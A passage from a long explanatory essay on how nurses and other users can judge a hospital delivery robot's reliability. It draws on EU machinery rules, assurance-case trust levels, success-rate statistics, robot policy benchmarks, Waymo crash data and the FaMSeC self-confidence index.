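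None of this obliges anyone to tell the nurse very much. The European Union defines instructions for use as information on the machine's intended and proper use, precautions and safety, and how to keep it safe and fit for purpose throughout its life. The manufacturer provides them when the machine goes on sale or into service. According to a European Parliament summary, they must be in a language that users easily understand and will be digital unless the customer asks for paper. For industrial robots, Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* directs users to a section of ISO 10218 headed "Information for Use".

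European law also puts informing users last. According to a copy of the requirements reproduced by Certifico, the manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise the risk, then protect people from what remains, and then inform users of the residual risks and any training they need. This order is sensible for safety because a guard works even when nobody has read the manual. But it means that the nurse is told mainly about leftover dangers, such as wet floors, and only once, before the first delivery.

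### When the robot changes

Evidence about a robot applies to the version that engineers tested, and robots with learned policies change often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, therefore proposes tying every claim to the versions of the system and its model, the tasks, the robot's body and tools, its surroundings, the people with authority over it, and the required levels of performance and risk. An assurance case is a broader form of safety case that may also cover performance. It would end by stating what the robot can do, in which conditions and to which criteria. It would also state the supporting evidence and assumptions, and which changes would require another check.

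The proposed list of such changes includes retraining or replacing the model, updating the firmware, replacing or recalibrating a sensor, and changing a tool, the load or the workspace. It also includes new users, new tasks and accidents. Evidence gathered with one gripper or in one building does not establish that the robot will work safely with another gripper or in another building.

A change to a robot need not invalidate its whole safety argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing which claims each change affects. If a porter knocks the scanner and a technician recalibrates it, someone should repeat the braking tests but need not repeat the fire drills. The effects of a new policy are harder to isolate, because retraining can alter the robot's behaviour in any situation. The new policy might raise the share of punctual deliveries from 85% to 90% by taking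 the robot closer to blind doorways. The survey therefore argues that a better average score does not justify installing an update.

European law has a narrower concept, the "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, this is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain further protective measures. An update that made the robot late every afternoon without endangering anyone would not qualify, nor would one that the manufacturer had planned. Either update could matter more than a new protective guard to a nurse who has spent a month learning how the robot behaves.

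The survey also proposes six levels of trustworthiness. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim fit for deployment | A promotional video of a successful delivery |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision | One fixed route in a service corridor, with a porter walking behind |
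| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help | It drives itself, but a porter handles the lift |
| T3 | A whole task in validated conditions | It completes runs on tested routes and calls for help in time |
| T4 | Several tasks, including recovery from foreseeable failures without immediate help | It carries drugs and linen, and retreats to a bay if its planner fails |
| T5 | Claims that people keep valid as the robot and its setting change | It continues through updates and a move to a new wing, with fresh checks |

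A level applies to a robot in a particular task and setting, so the same machine could be at T3 on the night run and at T0 in a wing where nobody has tested it. Its level also cannot exceed that of its weakest safety-critical dimension, so an excellent policy does not make up for poor monitoring. These are good rules, but a label such as "highly trustworthy", the name for T4, makes them easy to ignore. A nurse who sees it on the robot's side will probably think it describes the robot in general. The survey leaves numerical thresholds for the levels to standards for each field, and it presents the levels as a tool for analysis, not a certification scheme.

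### What certification does best

The case for certification is strong, partly because certification is independent of the robot. If a knock has bent the scanner, the robot may both drive badly and forecast badly, because both depend on the scanner's readings. Measuring the robot's braking distance with a tape measure does not rely on those readings. However, certification may not be independent of the manufacturer, who may have done the testing.

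Certification can also deal with hazards too rare to show up in daily use. Suppose a fault makes the robot crush someone's foot once in 100,000 runs. A hospital that runs the robot 20 times a day would wait nearly fourteen years, on average, to see it happen. Engineers can look for the fault sooner by feeding the robot false sensor readings, delaying its messages or draining its battery, and seeing what it does.

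Users cannot detect some dangers however long they watch a robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. An engineer with the right equipment can measure how hard a robot can hit, but a nurse could watch a thousand uneventful deliveries without finding out.

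A certificate or marking also makes a named party accountable. European authorities can act against a manufacturer whose machine does not conform, including by recalling it. Accountability matters most for people who never decided to rely on the robot. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because it began to pull over when it should have stayed still. The operator later paid a settlement of several million dollars. No forecast shown to the passenger would have protected the pedestrian. Similarly, a forecast shown to a nurse who sends out a hospital robot would not protect a visitor in a corridor three floors away.

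### Whether this delivery will arrive

Certificates, standards and safety arguments do not establish whether a robot will deliver today's antibiotic within ten minutes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. A robot that waits outside a full lift for forty minutes has failed safely. Suppose that 85 of 100 runs arrive on time, but in three of those the robot squeezes dangerously past a visitor, and that the 15 late runs are all safe. The safe-success rate, the share of runs that complete the task without an unacceptable violation, is 82%. A safety certifier will worry about the three dangerous runs, but the nurse also has to worry about the 15 late ones.

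Making a robot safer can make it less punctual. A robot that halves its speed whenever someone is within two metres is safer for visitors, but it will arrive later on a crowded Sunday.

One way to narrow the gap is to keep updating the safety case once the robot is in service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a scheme in which software checks before each task whether the assumptions behind the evidence still hold. It checks the robot's configuration and health, its surroundings, the permissions and supervision required, and whether fallback is available. It can then allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For example, it might limit the robot to half speed if nobody has tested the brakes since the scanner was recalibrated. Monitoring continues during the task, and any problems are used to update the safety case.

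Such a check gives the nurse information about today, which a certificate cannot, but its usefulness depends on which conditions the claim covers. Suppose the case for the earlier robot, which arrives on time on 98% of night runs and 72% of runs in visiting hours, claims at least 95% punctuality. The evidence supports that claim only at night, so the software refuses every run on Sunday afternoon. That is the right decision for the antibiotic, which needed a chance above 80%, but it wastes a nurse's time when the load is clean linen, for which 17% was enough. If the hospital widens the conditions to cover both periods, the claim must fall to the average of 85%, and the software will let the antibiotic go on Sunday even though its chance of arriving on time is still 72%.

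The check may also come too late, because the robot can leave the pharmacy under validated conditions and then meet the crowd at the lift. One of the open problems the survey lists is how to recognise a departure from validated conditions early enough to act on it.

### Showing a proof to lay people

A nurse might still rely on a robot differently after learning that a proof or certificate exists. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on investment advice rather than robots. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second read that the testing organisation TÜV had certified the AI, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly.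 The rest had a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | People | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, with proof | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly among the three AI groups. The group with the proof had a higher median investment, which prompted the suggestion that a proof might change what people do without changing the trust they report. That is possible, since trust and reliance are different, but the experiment does not establish it. Individual answers varied so widely that, about a quarter of the time, chance alone would produce a gap in mean investment as large as the one between the group with the proof and the group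 with no information.

The proof did affect how well people thought they understood the adviser. On a five-point scale, their confidence that they knew how it worked and what its limits were averaged 2.95 without information and 3.30 with the proof, a significant difference. The study did not test whether they really understood it better. A robot user who feels well informed after reading about a proof might look less carefully for conditions the proof doesn't cover.

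The adviser's results affected participants' ratings far more than its credentials did. Tausch and colleagues next told half the participants that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Ratings of its dependability averaged 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though participants read that the market was partly responsible for both results. A nurse whose certified robot has just brought an antibiotic seven minutes late may similarly judge it less dependable.

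The money was imaginary and the explanation of the proof was short, so the results might differ for a real decision with a clearer explanation. There was also no correct amount to invest, so even a large effect would not have shown that people relied on the adviser more appropriately. Tausch and colleagues also cite work from 1999 by Houston and Taylor on a seal for shopping websites. The seal covered a shop's business practices and security, but it raised customers' expectations of the products. A nurse could similarly misread the CE marking on a delivery robot and expect the robot to be punctual.

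## Success rates and operating records

Unlike a CE marking, a log of past deliveries gives direct evidence of punctuality. Suppose the hospital's log shows that 45 of 50 runs to one ward arrived within ten minutes. Any nurse can understand the 90% success rate, but it is harder to judge how strong a conclusion 50 runs can support, and whether those runs resemble the one the nurse is about to order.

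### What 45 out of 50 supports

Even if every run has the same unknown chance p of arriving on time, luck affects the log. For a robot with a true rate of 85%, about one in five sets of 50 runs would include at least 45 on-time arrivals.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is a common way to express this uncertainty. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate p̂ is within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In symbols, |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. Solving for p gives the two limits:

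(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 successes in 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%. If many hospitals each logged 50 runs and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The first row below comes from *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which lists the interval for every possible result of ten trials.

| Record | Success rate | 95% interval |
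|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

For a single delivery, the nurse should use the best estimate, close to 90%. The width of the interval shows how easily results from the next few weeks could change that estimate.

A robot with a perfect record may still fail. If it fails with probability f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Fifty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a slightly stricter convention and calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials establish only that the success rate is at least 83.2%. A success rate of 99% might be too low for the surgeon's blood, and establishing even that rate would take about 300 runs without a failure.

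These calculations assume that the runs are independent and comparable, but deliveries often are not independent. If a lift breaks down one afternoon and delays five runs, the log shows five failures with a single cause. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per day and ρ is the correlation between results on the same day. With ten runs a day and a correlation of 0.1, 50 runs count as about 26 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 73% and 97%.

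### An average over different conditions

An overall success rate applies to every run only if each run has the same chance of success. Suppose a hospital robot's log shows that it arrived on time in 40 of 40 runs through empty corridors and 5 of 10 through crowded ones. Its overall rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but a nurse on a crowded ward should expect only about 50% of runs to arrive on time.

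Ten runs is a small sample, and the interval for 5 successes is wide, from 24% to 76%, but that is still enough for some decisions. By the earlier thresholds, the nurse should carry an urgent antibiotic through the crowd by hand and can leave clean linen to the robot.

The overall rate also depends on when people choose to send the robot. In this log, four runs in five were through empty corridors, perhaps because the nurses were being careful. If they become more confident because of the 90% figure and send it into crowds half the time, the rate will fall to about 75%, even though the robot has not changed.

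Changes that look trivial to a person can sharply lower a robot's success rate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested one policy for wiping up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of 50 runs with a white towel and a short blue mug, a setup that resembled its training. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, it succeeded in 28% of 50 runs. The average of 54% is a poor estimate of the success rate in either setup.

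Changing a robot's operating conditions can also eliminate a failure. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025), a simulated robot had to turn a cup upside down. In 89 of 200 runs under normal conditions, it never left its starting position. This failure disappeared when the team altered the conditions, so a robot's record under ordinary conditions is not necessarily the best it can do.

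### How researchers test robot policies

Roboticists often test a policy only 10 to 60 times, which is enough to detect a large difference between policies but not a small one. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), one policy assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts and the next best in 11 of 30, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% success rate takes about 356 runs of each policy, and even then the test would miss the difference one time in five.

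The Toyota team ran 1,800 real trials to test whether a policy trained on hundreds of tasks would do better at each one. They ran each policy 50 times per task in each set of conditions, and the operators did not know which policy they were testing. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran all the policies in random order, so changes in the light, for example, should have affected all the policies about equally. They reset the objects between runs by matching the camera view to a reference picture laid over it. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases.

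Policies given broad training and then some further training on a task did better overall than policies trained on that task alone. Their advantage was clearest in altered conditions. Of 16 familiar simulated tasks, they did significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under altered ones. The success rates would mean little to a buyer, because the Toyota team aimed for tasks that the policies would complete about half the time, to make differences between them easier to see.

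Testers cannot know in advance whether fifty runs will be too many or too few. If they apply an ordinary significance test after every run and stop as soon as it finds a difference, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called STEP. Testers first choose the maximum number of runs and the total risk of a false alarm they will accept. STEP spreads that risk over the runs and works out in advance which running scores justify stopping. When one towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and another in 92%, STEP needed 19 to 23 runs of each to tell them apart. In a test of how clutter affected a robot that put a carrot on a plate, the success rates were 59% and 68%, and STEP could not tell them apart after 100 runs each. If those were the true rates, a reliable answer would take about 500 runs each.

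Counting partial success can further reduce the number of runs needed. In Snyder, Badithela and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a running score X starts at 1. Each pair of runs multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of the task that the new and old policies completed, and ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each result counts. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a score of 20 is good evidence of an improvement. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy's share is always 0.5 higher, X grows by a quarter with each pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs. On five of the Toyota team's real tasks, for which the original plan used 500 runs, this method settled four comparisons in 286 runs, while STEP, which counts only complete successes, settled two in 376.

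Partial credit helps engineers choose a policy, but it can mislead users. A robot delivering an antibiotic has completed most of its task if it stops outside the ward door, but the patient still doesn't have the drug.

Simulation can also reduce the number of real runs needed if testers correct its scores against real results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) takes the average score over many simulated runs and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores on a smaller set of tasks tried both ways. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 95% of thousands of simulated runs. On 60 runs that engineers try both ways, it succeeds 93% of the time in simulation but only 80% in reality. The corrected estimate is 95 − 13, or 82%.

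One test of the method used a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to pick up other objects. The test included 60 objects in both reality and simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation alone. The extra simulations narrowed the interval for the average score from 18.7 to 16 points. Achieving the same interval without them would have taken over 25% more real testing. With a second policy, the saving was about 20%, but it disappeared when the hardest of four starting positions was left out. Among the other three positions, the simulated scores had almost no correlation with the real ones. Similarly, a hospital simulator that models the lifts inaccurately might be of little use for predicting late deliveries.

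All these methods can give a precise answer about one laboratory. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread its tests over seven universities, where evaluators chose their own tasks and compared two policies at a time without knowing which was which. They made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The comparisons came closer to the ranking from all the runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, but they had an advantage because both rankings used the same tasks and scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also criticises the study for giving neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

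In a larger project, *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robots outside the laboratory. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they made 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. They tested five specialised robot policies and three general AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without training any of them for the particular task. The general models were competitive with the specialised policies, but none was dependable. Attempts succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that evaluators rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

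The same project trained the specialised policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, recorded at the test site. After this training, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of attempts at five tasks with a two-armed robot. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap, but a buyer should ask whether a supplier's success rate was measured at the site where its robot's training demonstrations were recorded.

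Which policy performs best can depend on the site. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their sites into two random halves and ranked the policies separately in each. For two kinds of robot, the two halves gave the same order for about 85% of pairs. For a third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, they did so for only 59%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the largest public record of any robot in everyday use. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND argued that test driving alone could not establish their safety in a reasonable time. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars about twelve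 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The human rate has changed little since, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

Fleets have grown far beyond a hundred cars. The taxi company Waymo has now reported 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is almost Kalra and Paddock's distance, but their figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

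Less severe crashes are more common, so they allow firmer conclusions. Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with an expected 1,026 for human drivers.

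The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety released the newest independent study of crash rates in July 2026, using a smaller record of about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is based on about 64 crashes, so chance alone gives it an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, though an unfair comparison might. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

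The size of the advantage over human drivers depends partly on what researchers count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes Kusano and colleagues' study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The cars had 55% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report, but 80% fewer in which anyone reported an injury. The choice of human drivers for comparison seems to matter less, at least for insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

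Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varies considerably by city. In the institute's study, it was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the overall result.

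The 35% is therefore more relevant than the 68% to a passenger in San Francisco. But each percentage compares Waymo's cars with local human drivers, so it can be lower because the cars crash more or because the human drivers crash less. The comparison helps someone choose between a Waymo and a human driver, but someone deciding whether to travel at all also needs the crash rate itself.

### From many runs to one

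An algorithmic assurance is meant to help the user with the current run, but a success rate summarizes many runs. Israelsen and Ahmed count past results as a kind of assurance, but one that leaves the user to judge whether today's conditions resemble those in the log. For example, a nurse who sees a 90% success rate on a Sunday has to remember that there are more visitors that day, know that visitors slow the robot down, and guess by how much.

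The hospital could divide the log by condition. If the robot detects a crowd and the screen then shows "5 of 10 in crowded corridors", the record is close to a forecast. Any probability for a single run depends on treating that run as similar to others, real or simulated. The difference between a record and a forecast is therefore partly a matter of degree, and some forms of machine self-confidence include past experience as one factor.

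The drawback is that this takes many runs. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within h, a tester needs about z² × 0.25/h² runs, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a margin of ten percentage points, that is 96 runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise recommends about 100 real runs for each combination of conditions. With only ten runs, the margin is about ±30 points, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

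Suppose the hospital divides its log by six wards, three times of day and whether the lifts are busy. That makes 36 groups, which need 3,600 runs at 100 runs each. At 20 runs a day, this would take six months if the runs were spread evenly across the groups, and longer in practice because they would not be. If one ward orders two deliveries each Sunday afternoon, it will take nearly a year to collect 100 of them. A software update before then could make the older runs less reliable evidence of how the robot performs now.

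Dividing the log into more groups also produces more false patterns. Even if every interval is calculated correctly, about two of the 36 will miss the true rate by chance. Staff who search the log for the worst group may then blame a ward or a time of day for a result that was due to chance.

Statistical models can reduce the number of runs needed by sharing information between groups. Nguyen and colleagues tried only two systems on each task, too few to calculate a useful success rate for each task, so they gave each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and modelled the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A hospital could estimate one effect for each ward, one for each time of day and one for busy lifts, and add them up. This would take far fewer runs than collecting enough for each of the 36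 groups, but the estimates would be wrong where conditions interact, as busy lifts and the choice of floor do.

The hospital cannot use the log to estimate the robot's reliability in conditions the log doesn't cover, however it divides the runs. If builders close the main corridor tomorrow and the robot has never used the detour, the hospital has no past runs on the detour to count.

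## The robot's forecast before a task

A hospital can get a forecast for a detour without any past runs through it, if the robot has a map of the detour and a world model that covers it. A computer simulates the delivery a hundred times and counts the runs that reach the ward within ten minutes. The forecast will mislead the nurse if the world model is wrong, or if someone summarizes the hundred arrival times with a badly chosen number.

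Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a method for producing such forecasts and examining what they depend on. It grew out of Matthew Aitken's five-part score, and Israelsen and colleagues described it in detail in 2025.

### Five factors

FaMSeC divides machine self-confidence into five factors, each covering a different way a delivery can go wrong. The hospital examples are illustrations.

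| Factor | Question | What could go wrong in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Has the robot turned the user's request into the right task? | The nurse wants speed, but the robot plans for a smooth ride |
| Model quality | Does the world model match reality? | The model has the lift arriving within a minute at all hours |
| Solver quality | Is the robot's planner good enough for this task? | The planner has too little time to search and picks a slow route |
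| Outcome assessment | Will the robot's policy produce results that meet the competency standard? | No route reaches the ward in ten minutes |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at this task and similar ones suggest? | Last month's runs to this ward were often late |

Israelsen and colleagues fully worked out only outcome assessment and solver quality. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, they took the other factors for granted in both calculations, assuming, for example, that the robot has understood the user perfectly and that its models describe the task perfectly. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) devised a measure of model quality, but the robot can't use it before setting out because it compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes on the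 way.

The other factors are harder to calculate because they concern how people set up the task, which leaves fewer numbers to compare. Engineers can test a world model by calculating how probable the robot's recorded experiences would be if the model were right, but a robot about to enter a new building has no such record. Intent alignment requires the robot's description of the task to include everything that matters to the user and to rank results as the user would. Researchers can test the ranking, for example by inferring people's preferences from their choices, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no way to test whether the description is complete.

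Past experience can include related tasks and what other robots have encountered. In the doughnut truck example, high fuel prices might lead the motorcycle gang to wait in ambush instead of giving chase. The truck's designers may not have foreseen this, but another company's truck may already have been ambushed this way.

*CAPEX* (2026) describes a working system in which a robot follows a plan made of waypoints and an AI model estimates the probability of reaching each one. Before every new attempt, software corrects these probabilities using the results of earlier attempts at the same task. The robot then follows the plan up to the next waypoint whose corrected probability is below a fixed threshold, and observes the scene again. Nobody has to label the results, because the robot's own controller records whether it reached each waypoint. On the first attempt there are no earlier results,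 so the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Other ways to assess a robot's competency

Israelsen and colleagues adopt a three-part classification of self-assessment methods. Test-based methods use statistics to compare a robot's predictions with a standard or with its observations. For example, Guyer and Dietterich calculate a calibrated probability that a robot's results will fall within a range the user has chosen. Learning-based methods train a robot on its own experience, sometimes with human feedback, to recognise the conditions in which it does well. Basich and colleagues use this approach to decide how much independence a robot should have in each situation. Knowledge-based methods rely on facts and rules that experts have written. A system by Frasca and colleagues stores what must be true before and after each step of a task, and it can answer questions about how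 long the task should take and where it might fail.

FaMSeC is mainly test-based because it compares simulated results with a standard, but it also uses a learned model to calculate solver quality and relies on knowledgeable people to set the standards. The families of methods have different requirements, so they suit different hospitals. With a knowledge-based method, the robot could explain that a locked fire door makes the delivery impossible, but only if somebody had written a rule about fire doors. A learning-based method needs a lot of experience, usually including failures. FaMSeC can forecast a delivery that the robot has never made, but it needs a world model that predicts whole deliveries.

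Many learned policies lack such a model. For these, *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the robot's first view of the scene. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines how well a policy's confidence before its first action matches its success rate.

In another test-based approach, the robot checks each of its designers' assumptions, such as that the floor is dry or that the wireless network works. Israelsen and colleagues object that a robot may depend on so many assumptions that nobody can list them all. A robot can also succeed when an assumption is false. On a wet floor, for example, it may still arrive on time, but less often. FaMSeC therefore simulates the combined effect of all the assumptions, although a simulation cannot reveal that one of them is false.

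### Outcome assessment

A robot's planner already measures how good a policy is by awarding points for desirable events and deducting them for undesirable ones. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total, but this total is a poor forecast for users. The point scale is arbitrary, since doubling every reward and penalty doubles the total without changing what the robot does. The expected total is also an average, so it does not show how much results vary. A robot that always takes 9.8 minutes has the same average time as one that takes 9 minutes on 80% of runs and 13 minutes on the rest, but only the first always meets a ten-minute limit.

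Outcome assessment instead compares the whole spread of simulated results with the competency standard:

1. Simulate the task many times and record a result z for each run, on a scale where higher is better.
2. Choose z*, the lowest acceptable result.
3. Calculate the average gain above z*, counting zero for runs that fall short. This is the upper partial moment, or UPM. Then calculate the average shortfall below z*, counting zero for runs that meet the standard. This is the lower partial moment, or LPM.
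4. Report (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM).

The ratio r = UPM/LPM comes from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments. It can take any value from zero to infinity, so Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a scale from −1 to 1 with the formula 2/(1 + e^(−log r)) − 1. Because e^(−log r) equals 1/r, the formula simplifies to (r − 1)/(r + 1), which equals the expression in step 4. An index of −1 means every simulated run fell short of the standard, 0 means the gains and shortfalls cancel out, and 1 means no run fell short.

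Suppose that 80 of 100 simulated deliveries arrive one minute early and 20 arrive three minutes late. UPM is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8 minutes, and LPM is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 minutes. Their difference, 0.2 minutes (12 seconds), is how early the deliveries arrive on average. Their sum, 1.4 minutes, is the average distance from the limit in either direction. The index is the difference divided by the sum, or about 0.14. It is low, even though 80% of deliveries are on time, because the average delivery is only 12 seconds early.

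Conlon and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, on which they call scores from 0.4 to 0.6 "fair" confidence, scores from 0.6 to 0.75 "good", and higher scores "very good". On this scale, the index in the example becomes 0.57, or "fair". A nurse might reasonably take "fair" to mean that the robot is about as likely to be late as on time, and a nurse who saw the number would probably read it as a 57% chance. Either reading would underestimate the robot, which has an 80% chance of arriving on time.

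### One set of runs, four labels

The label depends heavily on what the index measures. All the scores below come from the same 100 simulated runs.

| What the index measures | Scale from −1 to 1 | Scale from 0 to 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 0.60 | 0.80 | Very good |
| Whole minutes early or late, plus one for each punctual run | 0.45 | 0.73 | Good |
| Minutes early or late | 0.14 | 0.57 | Fair |
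| Minutes early or late, squared | −0.38 | 0.31 | Bad |

If only success and failure count, the index is (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.6. On the scale from 0 to 1, this version equals the probability of success. Israelsen and colleagues recommend it for tasks with only two possible results.

Conlon and colleagues give the version that adds one for results that come in steps, so that a run that exactly meets the standard still counts as a gain. But adding one makes the score depend on the unit of measurement. When the same runs are measured in seconds, the extra one hardly matters, and their label changes from "good" back to "fair".

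Squaring the margins gives long delays more weight. Israelsen and colleagues allow for this version but prefer plain averages, which they think are easier for users to understand.

The best measure depends on the harm a late delivery causes. If any late delivery wastes the same fifty minutes, as in the earlier example, the nurse needs only the probability that the robot will be late. If the harm grows with each minute, the nurse also needs to know how late it is likely to be. The standard index combines both, but it lets early arrivals offset late ones, even though giving four patients their antibiotics a minute early does little for a fifth who waits an extra three minutes.

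The index can therefore rank robots in the wrong order. Suppose another robot arrives four minutes early on half its runs and one minute late on the other half. Its UPM is 2 minutes, its LPM is 0.5 minutes and its index is 0.6. The first robot's index is only 0.14, even though it is late on just a fifth of its runs. For a drug that must arrive within ten minutes, the first robot is better, despite its lower index.

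The index also doesn't distinguish a narrow margin from a wide one when every simulated run is on time. If every run arrives one second early, LPM is zero and the index is 1, the same as if every run arrived five minutes early, even though a slightly slower lift could make all the one-second runs late. The index therefore leaves out the kind of safety margin that Israelsen and colleagues use to motivate it, in which a bridge that can carry twice its expected load inspires more confidence than one that can barely carry it.

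Small samples make a perfect index more likely. Conlon and colleagues used only ten simulated runs for each forecast because their detailed simulator was slow, taking about 46 seconds per forecast. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in all ten runs about one time in nine, giving it an index of 1. This is tolerable for a small robot in a laboratory, but a nurse who orders nine deliveries a day from such a robot would see about one unwarranted perfect score daily.

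A further difficulty is that one number may have to cover several goals. The doughnut truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination and loses 100 for each step and 1,000 if the gang catches it. To meet a standard of zero points, it must arrive within ten steps without being caught. The index is −1 on a map where capture is certain, and it rises on maps with more escape routes. But a truck that escapes the gang by taking a longer route loses points at every step. The index therefore mainly measures how quickly the truck arrives and is a poor measure of how well it evades the gang. Israelsen and colleagues suggest calculating a separate index for each goal. A hospital could have one for punctuality and another for spills.

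### Solver quality

A low outcome assessment may mean that the task is too hard or that the robot has planned it badly. Solver quality, a measure of how good the robot's planner is, helps distinguish the two. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) compare the robot to an athlete. Solver quality corresponds to the athlete's ability, and outcome assessment to the prospects in a particular game. An excellent player may be on a team too far behind to win, while a poor player may misjudge the team's chances.

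Ideally, engineers would compare the robot's plan with the best possible plan. But a robot that could calculate the best plan would simply use it. The comparison is therefore with a trusted planner, which has more time or computing power than the robot has on board. Even the trusted planner may be too slow to run before each delivery, so engineers do most of the work in advance:

1. They run the trusted planner on many practice tasks and simulate the results.
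2. They train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the trusted planner's average result and its spread from a few features of the task.
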